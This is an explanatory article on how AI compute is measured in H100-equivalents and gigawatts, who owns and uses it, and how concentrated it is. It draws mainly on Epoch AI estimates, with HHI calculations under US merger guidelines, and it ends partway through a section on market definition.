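# Concentration of AI compute and the speed at which large developers can reallocate it

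## What AI compute is and how it is counted

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run artificial-intelligence models. It consists of specialised chips installed and running in data centres, the networks that connect them, and the electricity that powers them. The companies that train the most capable general models, which the industry calls frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each uses hundreds of thousands of chips or more but seldom publishes the number, so nearly every figure for a developer's compute is an outside estimate. To judge these estimates, it helps to know what the hardware is, what different computing jobs require, and how analysts derive chip counts from limited disclosures.

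### From the chip to the campus

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. The hardware stores a neural network as large tables of numbers (its parameters), and both training and running the network consist mostly of multiplying those tables. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on more precise 16-bit numbers, according to *Chip Specifications*, a reference page from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. It also has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 3.35 terabytes a second. Depending on the job, either arithmetic speed or memory speed can be the limit on how fast the chip works.

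Chips rarely work alone. A standard H100 server holds eight of them, and inside it each chip has a 450-gigabyte-a-second link to its neighbours. The link to other servers carries 400 gigabits a second, which is 50 gigabytes, or a ninth as much. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, pushes that boundary outwards by putting 72 chips into one rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Such a rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual figure for a data centre that does no AI work, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and most of the public estimates in this field are its work.)

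A cluster is a group of servers or racks whose network is fast enough for all the chips to work on one job. A campus is the whole site, including the buildings, the cooling plant, the grid connection and often a power station. One campus may hold several clusters. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI, occupies 875 acres, and Epoch AI expects it to cost about $32 billion to build and equip and to need as much electricity as the city of Seattle. A company's fleet is every chip it can use, owned or rented, across all sites.

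### Training, experiments and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips each do a share of the computation, exchange their results and adjust the parameters, repeating these steps for weeks. A slow link or a failed chip holds up all the other chips, so training needs one big cluster with a very good network. Developers have mostly kept each run inside a single site because a connection between distant data centres adds places where the run can break.

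Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that developers use a great deal of compute on experiments at various scales before the run that produces the finished model. Experiments need the same kind of chips as training runs but usually far fewer at once, and many can run in parallel without exchanging data. R&D compute includes experiments, training and other internal work on new models.

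Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. It puts more strain on memory bandwidth than training does. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. The study notes *Memory-Bound Inference* give the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which fills 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 needs about 4.2 milliseconds to read that much, so it can produce at most about 238 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are almost idle during the reads.

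The solution is to read the parameters once for many users. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip produces the most tokens when it handles many requests together, but each user then gets a somewhat slower response. Companies can group only so many requests, because people notice when a chatbot is slow to start or continue its answer. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, now tests for both delays (AIwire, 2025).

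Distance from the user adds little delay compared with the time it takes to generate an answer. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while Epoch AI estimates that a thousand-word answer takes on the order of ten seconds to generate. An inference fleet can therefore be spread across many sites, none of which has to be near a city.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly equal amounts of compute for R&D and inference in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024.

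### The companies involved

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Google designs the TPU and Amazon the Trainium, largely for their own data centres, while AMD and Huawei sell their chips to others. Designers mostly outsource manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

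A chip's owner is whoever buys and installs it. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that all of them except Meta are also major cloud providers, so they rent out some of their chips. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Developers either get their chips from a parent company or rent them. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs receive a share of the chips that Google and Meta own. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses data centres owned by its parent, SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware.

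These roles overlap a good deal. Google designs the TPU, owns millions of chips, gives some to DeepMind and rents others to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. SpaceX also agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its older data centre near Memphis. A phrase like "Google's compute" can mean either the chips Google owns or the chips its AI laboratory can use, and the two totals differ by millions of chips.

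### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Engineers measure the size of a computing job in operations (FLOP) and the speed of a machine in operations per second (FLOP/s), two units that are easy to confuse. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has a figure, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the size of a job by the speed of the machine gives the time it takes. Running at their full 8-bit rate, 100,000 H100s would finish a job the size of Grok 4's in about 29 days, or in about 58 days at the full 16-bit rate. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

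Fleets mix chips with very different performance, so the number of chips alone is not a very useful measure. Compute is commonly counted in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. Epoch AI (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate.

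The third measure is electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Companies are more willing to discuss power than the other measures, although it reflects computation only indirectly. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its own capacity over time. Its year-end figures were about 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. The 2025 capacity would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

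### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) turns that disclosure into chips in three steps.

The gigawatts could refer to IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, or to gross power, which adds cooling and other losses and can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. The model assigns a 90% probability to IT power. One reason is that the gross reading would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. That reason depends on a prior expectation about the answer, so the separate check below is useful. With small allowances for rounding and reporting error, 1,900 MW becomes about 1,950 MW of IT power.

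The model next estimates which chips OpenAI added. OpenAI has not published a list of its chips, but it mostly uses Nvidia's and mostly rents them on long contracts, so the mix it added in a given year presumably resembles what Nvidia sold that year, shifted by a few months for installation. The model therefore divides the new megawatts among chip types in proportion to the total power needed by the chips of each type that Nvidia sold. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each, and OpenAI added 100 MW, the model assigns 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, which makes 40,000 chips of each type.

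The last step converts power into a number of chips, and that number into H100e. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power, and a typical overhead of 14% for other IT equipment brings that to about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell chip in its usual rack comes to about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e.

| Quantity in the model | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stated power, end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | fixed |
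| Allowance for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT or gross power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Factor for errors in the figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale and first use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Overhead beyond the server | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e |

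The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. The fleet would come to about 1.3 million H100e if all 1,950 MW powered H100s, and about 2.4 million if it all powered Blackwells. OpenAI may have received new chips sooner or later than Nvidia's average customer, and there is no way to tell which from the power figure alone. A rough check by hand, with about three Hoppers (the H100's generation) to every two Blackwells, gives 945 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.84 million. That is somewhat above the model's median, at least partly because the check leaves out OpenAI's remaining A100s, which do less work per watt. For quick conversions, 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt is close enough for a late-2025 fleet but will be too low for newer ones.

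Spending provides a separate check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at the hourly prices of the time would rent about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million). The agreement with the power-based estimate is reassuring but may owe a little to luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

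### What the unit leaves out

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 and therefore counts as one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it at 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. In the 7-billion-parameter example above, the faster memory would raise the ceiling for a single user by over 40%. A November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page used an index that includes memory and communication. It found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Rated speed can also overstate a chip's actual performance, as Epoch AI warns about its figures for Huawei.

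When Epoch AI writes that a developer "used" 1.74 million H100e, it means that the developer had them available. The count doesn't measure how heavily the chips are used, so a rented chip that sits idle counts the same as a busy one.

A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the hardware must then be shipped, stored and installed. CoreWeave said installation took it about three months in early 2025, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks delayed many early Blackwell systems for months, and chips stay in a warehouse when their site lacks enough electricity.

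Sales are growing so fast that recent chips make up a large part of all the chips ever sold, so even a short delay between sale and operation greatly reduces the total in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide sales had reached roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 9% of the largest total and nearly 15% of the smallest, so any figure for a company's share depends on which total is used.

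An H100e count helps a good deal in measuring how concentrated AI compute is, both among its owners and among the developers that use it. It helps less in estimating how fast a large developer can move existing capacity from one use to another, for instance from serving customers to training a new model, because that speed depends on memory, networks and contracts, which the unit ignores.

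## Who owns, uses and controls AI compute

An AI chip can be owned, used and controlled by different companies. For example, CoreWeave may buy and install a chip, Microsoft may rent it, and one of Microsoft's customers may run a model on it. A chip's user is the company that has it available for research, training or customer requests. Operational control is the power to decide what the chip runs, including when to move it from one job to another. A contract can give that power to the renter, leave it with the owner, or divide it so that neither can act alone.

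Published estimates cover ownership and use but not operational control, although writers often say "control" when they mean ownership. For example, when Epoch AI launched its ownership data, it announced that five companies "now control about two-thirds of the world's compute". The data assign each chip to its owner, and Epoch AI warns that the data do not track usage.

### Three cases where the answers differ

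Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and handles customers' requests on chips it provides. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI has no operational control over these chips, so OpenAI can't move them to a training run. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these services until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now receives none. Epoch AI excludes this capacity from its estimate for OpenAI, but puts it at up to roughly 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. At the end of 2025, that upper figure would have been about 435,000 H100e.

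Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models in much the same way, but Anthropic pays for the chips, books everything the customers pay as its own revenue, and passes a share to the cloud company. Epoch AI therefore counts this capacity as Anthropic's, and infers its size from the payments to the cloud companies. Anthropic reportedly gives them around half of its gross margin on these sales (the revenue left after the cost of serving the customers). If that margin is between 40% and 80% of revenue, the cloud companies receive 20% to 40% of revenue. They received $360 million in 2025, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so these sales used only about 10% of its total compute.

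The two estimates follow the companies' accounts, which are a poor guide to who controls the chips. Anthropic pays for the chips behind Amazon's service but may be unable to switch them to research. Whether the cloud companies' services are counted moderately affects comparisons between developers. On Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Excluding these services for both developers raises the ratio to about 1.6, and including them for both, using the high estimate for Microsoft, raises it to about 1.8.

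At Google the owner is clear but the user is hard to identify. According to the company's chief financial officer, about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, but it also includes most of the Gemini models that DeepMind develops and Cloud sells to businesses. The other half serves DeepMind's research and training, the consumer versions of Gemini, and many other products, among them advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind-related work takes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

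0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Google had about 3.42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, so DeepMind's share comes to about 1.58 million.

Both percentages are partly guesswork. The 35% rests on a comparison with competitors. Epoch AI believes that Anthropic and OpenAI both sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic's entire inference capacity was probably below 1 million H100e, so business use of Gemini probably was too. One piece of evidence for the 57% is a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of what OpenAI spent on R&D, and DeepMind pays much less per unit of compute because it uses Google's own TPUs. SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, in which DeepMind's training alone takes roughly 40% of all Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the even split that Google reports,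 because it would leave only a fifth of the internal half for consumer requests, advertising and all other internal uses.

Ownership can also be unclear. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre near Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. Companies that own compute can also rent it from others. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

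### Five owners with 71% of the total

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and Nvidia chips made up the rest.

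These figures start from chip sales. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and doesn't publish how much each one buys. It does say that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is split among them. From these sources, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

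Epoch AI then checks some of the shares against capital spending. Analysts had estimated Meta's share at 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's rapidly growing budget. That seems unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the 2025 figure to 13%.

A share of revenue also understates a large buyer's share of chips, because large buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, their share of chips is (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times their share of revenue. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. The five companies have around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their share of total compute is higher, at 71%, mostly because of Google's and Amazon's own chips.

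CoreWeave is probably the next-largest owner of Nvidia chips, with about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025 and about 70,000 more bought but waiting for power. This estimate is consistent with its 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion, since a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion at typical rental prices. xAI owned about 550,000 H100e. The remaining owners include dozens of smaller neoclouds, Tesla with about 120,000 H100e, and companies outside the United States that build data centres with their governments' encouragement.

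Epoch AI's earlier releases gave the five hyperscalers a smaller share, about 60% at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds at the end of 2025, mainly because Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in the world total. It had failed to subtract them from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%, until a correction on 15 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). Reducing the total by 5% raises the two shares to roughly 63% and 70%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. In both versions, the share has risen by seven or eight percentage points since early 2024.

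Other revisions have been of similar size. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. The difference is equivalent to about 720,000 H100e, nearly as much as CoreWeave's running fleet. A change of one or two percentage points in the hyperscalers' share is therefore too small to mean much.

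The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 50% of the world's rated 8-bit compute but about 73% of its modelled capacity for agentic inference, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A company with many Blackwells would therefore have a larger share of agentic inference capacity than of H100-equivalent compute. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the newest Blackwell systems achieved only about half the calculated throughput in a test with the Kimi K3 model.

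### Five developers with probably less than half

The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to five frontier developers, in H100e. The 2024 figures come from the same project but are based on less evidence.

| Developer | End of 2024, median | End of 2025, median | End of 2025, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
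| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two well-documented data centres. Even so, the Epoch AI documentation gives a slightly different estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

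Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, and the real gap may be larger. Anthropic had about 74% of OpenAI's capacity by the memo's figures but reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Part of this discrepancy may have arisen because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and used cheaper chips. Project Rainier, the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, is physical evidence of a large fleet. It held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips.

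For Meta, the uncertainty is how it divides its chips between Meta Superintelligence Labs and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half, with a range from a third to four-fifths. It admits that this estimate is rough, as it is based partly on off-hand remarks on a podcast.

All five developers are American. Epoch AI (2026) believes they had more compute than any other developers in 2025 and 2026, but it has not yet estimated how much the leading Chinese developers had.

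The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if chips took three months to go from sale to operation, or 51% of 12 million if they took six. But the estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs already assume a typical delay, so a longer one would reduce them too. Using the low end of Epoch AI's range for the proportion of Google's and Meta's chips in operation reduces the sum to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. Including Microsoft's services for OpenAI models could raise that share to just over half. "Less than half" is a reasonable central estimate, but the share could be slightly above or below half if installation was slow.

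Google and Meta use some of the remaining compute themselves. Google operated about 1.8 million H100e for purposes other than DeepMind's, though it rented some to Anthropic and other developers. Meta had about 0.8 million, mostly for recommender systems. Those systems are now large neural networks, and they make money. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% increase in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram.

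Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest, but it thinks the users probably include smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and projects in image and sound generation, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, which may be quite large.

Epoch AI's changelog lists only the first release of these user estimates, on 3 September 2026. Later evidence concerns individual companies. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its reported spending on cloud compute in all of 2025 was $6.8 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion per quarter, so the gap between the two companies has probably narrowed. SpaceXAI had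 about 1.1 million H100e available by mid-2026, even after SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

### If two developers keep outgrowing the rest

The five developers' combined compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of such a difference with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, for example by quadrupling while the total triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

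| Years from start | Share of the two developers | Growth of everyone else's compute in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the fifth. It would exceed 100% in the sixth year, so the difference in growth has to end by then. This difference has little effect on other users for the first few years, since their compute still more than doubles annually. By the fifth year, nearly all new chips go to the two developers.

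The scenario's starting point is about right. The December 2025 medians for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 18% of the world's operating compute with a one-quarter delay, and 24% with a two-quarter delay. The growth rates are less certain. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's rated compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a little less than the scenario assumes. If OpenAI and Anthropic still quadrupled their compute annually, their share would pass 80% in just over three years. If their growth also slowed to 2.6-fold a year, their share would not change. The change in their share depends on the ratio between the two growth rates, and a couple of years of data are not enough to establish that ratio.

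Contracts could slow OpenAI and Anthropic well before they run out of chips to rent. Cloud companies have already committed much of the remaining compute to other customers for years ahead. OpenAI or Anthropic can sometimes take over another company's capacity, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but each deal needs a willing seller. Google and Meta also have their own laboratories to supply. If those laboratories expand just as fast, OpenAI and Anthropic will have less room to grow from the start.

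The harder limit is the production of new chips. Once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, even after allowing for better chips. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $4 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

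The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). This growth was faster than the roughly 70% a year that Epoch AI had expected in May. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were by then spending more than their operations brought in, so further doublings would depend on outside funding.

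Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects concentration to come sooner. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, reports his forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most usable AI compute by 2028. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. That efficiency gain explains why old chips will soon matter little, but it does not give the two developers a majority, because everyone else gets the other half of the new chips. For the forecast to come true, they would have to take clearly more than half of new capacity in 2028.

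All these projections are about compute use, not ownership. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic used 80% of the world's compute, they might own little of it and still rent most of it from cloud companies. That could change, since both are reportedly interested in investing in their own hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

### Large fleets and large sites

At the largest campuses, the owner is rarely the only user. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI.

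| Campus | Owner of the chips | Main user | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, near Memphis | SpaceX and outside investors | SpaceXAI, with a part for Anthropic | 1.1 million H100e, mid-2026 |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 0.67 million H100e, mid-2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 0.51 million H100e, March 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | Anthropic, since May 2026 | 0.28 million H100e |

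A developer with more total compute can have smaller individual sites. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 90% of its compute in the two Colossus data centres, with roughly 277,000 H100e in each. Anthropic had about 39% of its compute at Project Rainier. OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but Stargate Abilene, the only active site in its Stargate programme, held 250,000 H100e in September 2025, less than either Colossus data centre and about 14% of OpenAI's compute at the end of the year. Abilene may have grown by December, but even its March 2026 capacity would have been only 29% of OpenAI's December total.

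In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which held roughly 15% of its AI compute. The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000.

The difference matters most for training, since developers have mostly kept each large run within one site. Although SpaceXAI's fleet was much smaller than OpenAI's, it could have given a single job about as many chips as OpenAI could at Abilene. For experiments and inference, which can run in many places at once, total fleet size is a better guide.

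### The United States, China and everywhere else

More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to Epoch AI estimates that Understanding AI cites. American companies, which also build data centres abroad, own somewhat more than that. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% at the end of 2025, not counting smaller firms.

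According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. Their share had been falling. During 2025, Huawei became China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused.

China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100e that Nvidia had officially sold there since 2022. Including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6% and 13%. The highest figure is about half of Google's share. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American export rules still allowed in early 2026, but these chips count towards their foreign owners' shares.

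Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading countries in supercomputing, now have only marginal shares. They caution that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many of the systems in their data are available remotely through cloud services.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They compiled the projects from news reports, government announcements and industry sources, and counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided its cloud service. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing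 capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, though the study probably undercounts them because China publishes little.

The operator's nationality matters because a government can make legal demands on its own companies even when they work abroad. The United States could have a legal claim over a data centre that another country built to be independent of American providers, if an American company operates it. Richardson and colleagues stress the difference between a legal claim and actual control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. Several governments may also have claims on the same site.

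The 48% American share is a rough figure because the researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. The share is 48% if none of those operators is American, and about 75% if they resemble the known ones. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so most of today's capacity is newer than the data.

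## Measures of concentration and what each one shows

Economists commonly reduce a list of shares to a single number in one of two ways. The simpler one, the concentration ratio, adds up the shares of the largest few holders. For the largest five it is

CR₅ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅

where *s*₁ is the biggest share, *s*₂ the next biggest, and so on. By ownership of AI compute, CR₅ was 71% at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's data used about 38% of the compute then running, if roughly 16 million H100e were running worldwide. The ratio ignores how the five divide their part. If Google owned 67% of the world's compute and four other companies owned 1% each, CR₅ would still be 71%. It also ignores everyone from sixth place down.

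The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring gives large holders extra weight. In the invented case above, the top five would contribute 4,493 points, compared with about 1,240 for the five actual owners. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two chips picked at random belong to the same company.

The HHI also has limitations. It doesn't change when two rivals swap market shares. It doesn't account for companies' dependence on each other, such as Anthropic renting chips from Google. Calculating it also requires the market's total compute, so someone has to decide which companies are in the market.

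### The HHI of five developers

The table shows the index based on Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, first counting only the five developers as the market and then counting all 16 million running H100e. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Developer | H100e | Share of the five | Squared | Share of 16 million | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
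| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 | 38.3% | 325 |

*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines shared by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) classifies a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The five developers exceed that threshold if they are treated as the whole market, but their shares of the world market contribute less than a fifth of the points needed to reach it.

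The 325 points are only part of the HHI, because other users hold the remaining 62%. The largest known part of that remainder is the compute Google and Meta run for themselves outside their AI laboratories. If all of it is counted as theirs, Google has about 2.3 million H100e and Meta about 1.8 million, and the five companies' contribution rises to about 525 points. If no other user was bigger than SpaceXAI, the rest could add at most 200 points. Microsoft or Amazon may well have used more than SpaceXAI, but the HHI would reach 1,800 only if some of the uncounted users were very large.

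The HHI of 2,220 mostly reflects the number of companies in the market. Five companies of equal size have an HHI of 2,000, which is the lowest possible for a market of five, so any five-company market is highly concentrated under the current guidelines. The differences in size between the developers add only about 220 points.

So the result depends heavily on including only five developers. Adding two more of SpaceXAI's size would lower the HHI to about 1,680. Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that its choice of these five largely reflects how far its research has progressed, since its researchers know the American industry best.

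The threshold was higher from 2010 to 2023, when the American agencies used 2,500 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and 2,220 would have fallen below it. The 2023 guidelines restored the figure the agencies had used from 1982. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later rejected calls to drop those guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that the FTC applies them to mergers involving AI.

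The guidelines deal with mergers, so a high HHI does not break any rule by itself. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either the resulting HHI is above 1,800 or the merged company has more than 30% of the market. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*.

If the market includes only the five developers, even a merger of the two smallest, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, would add 2 × 16.3 × 10.0 = 326 points to the HHI and trigger the presumption. In the world market, a merger of the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would add about 216 points but would not trigger the presumption, because the HHI would stay far below 1,800 and the merged developer would have only 21% of the compute.

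Compute can also become more concentrated without a merger. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic moved about 280,000 H100e from the smallest of the five developers to the third-largest. Based on the December figures, this shift would raise the narrow HHI by nearly 130 points, which exceeds the guidelines' threshold for a significant increase.

### Choosing the market

Competition authorities usually define a market by what buyers could switch to. They ask whether a single company selling everything in the proposed market could profitably raise its prices, or whether customers would go elsewhere.

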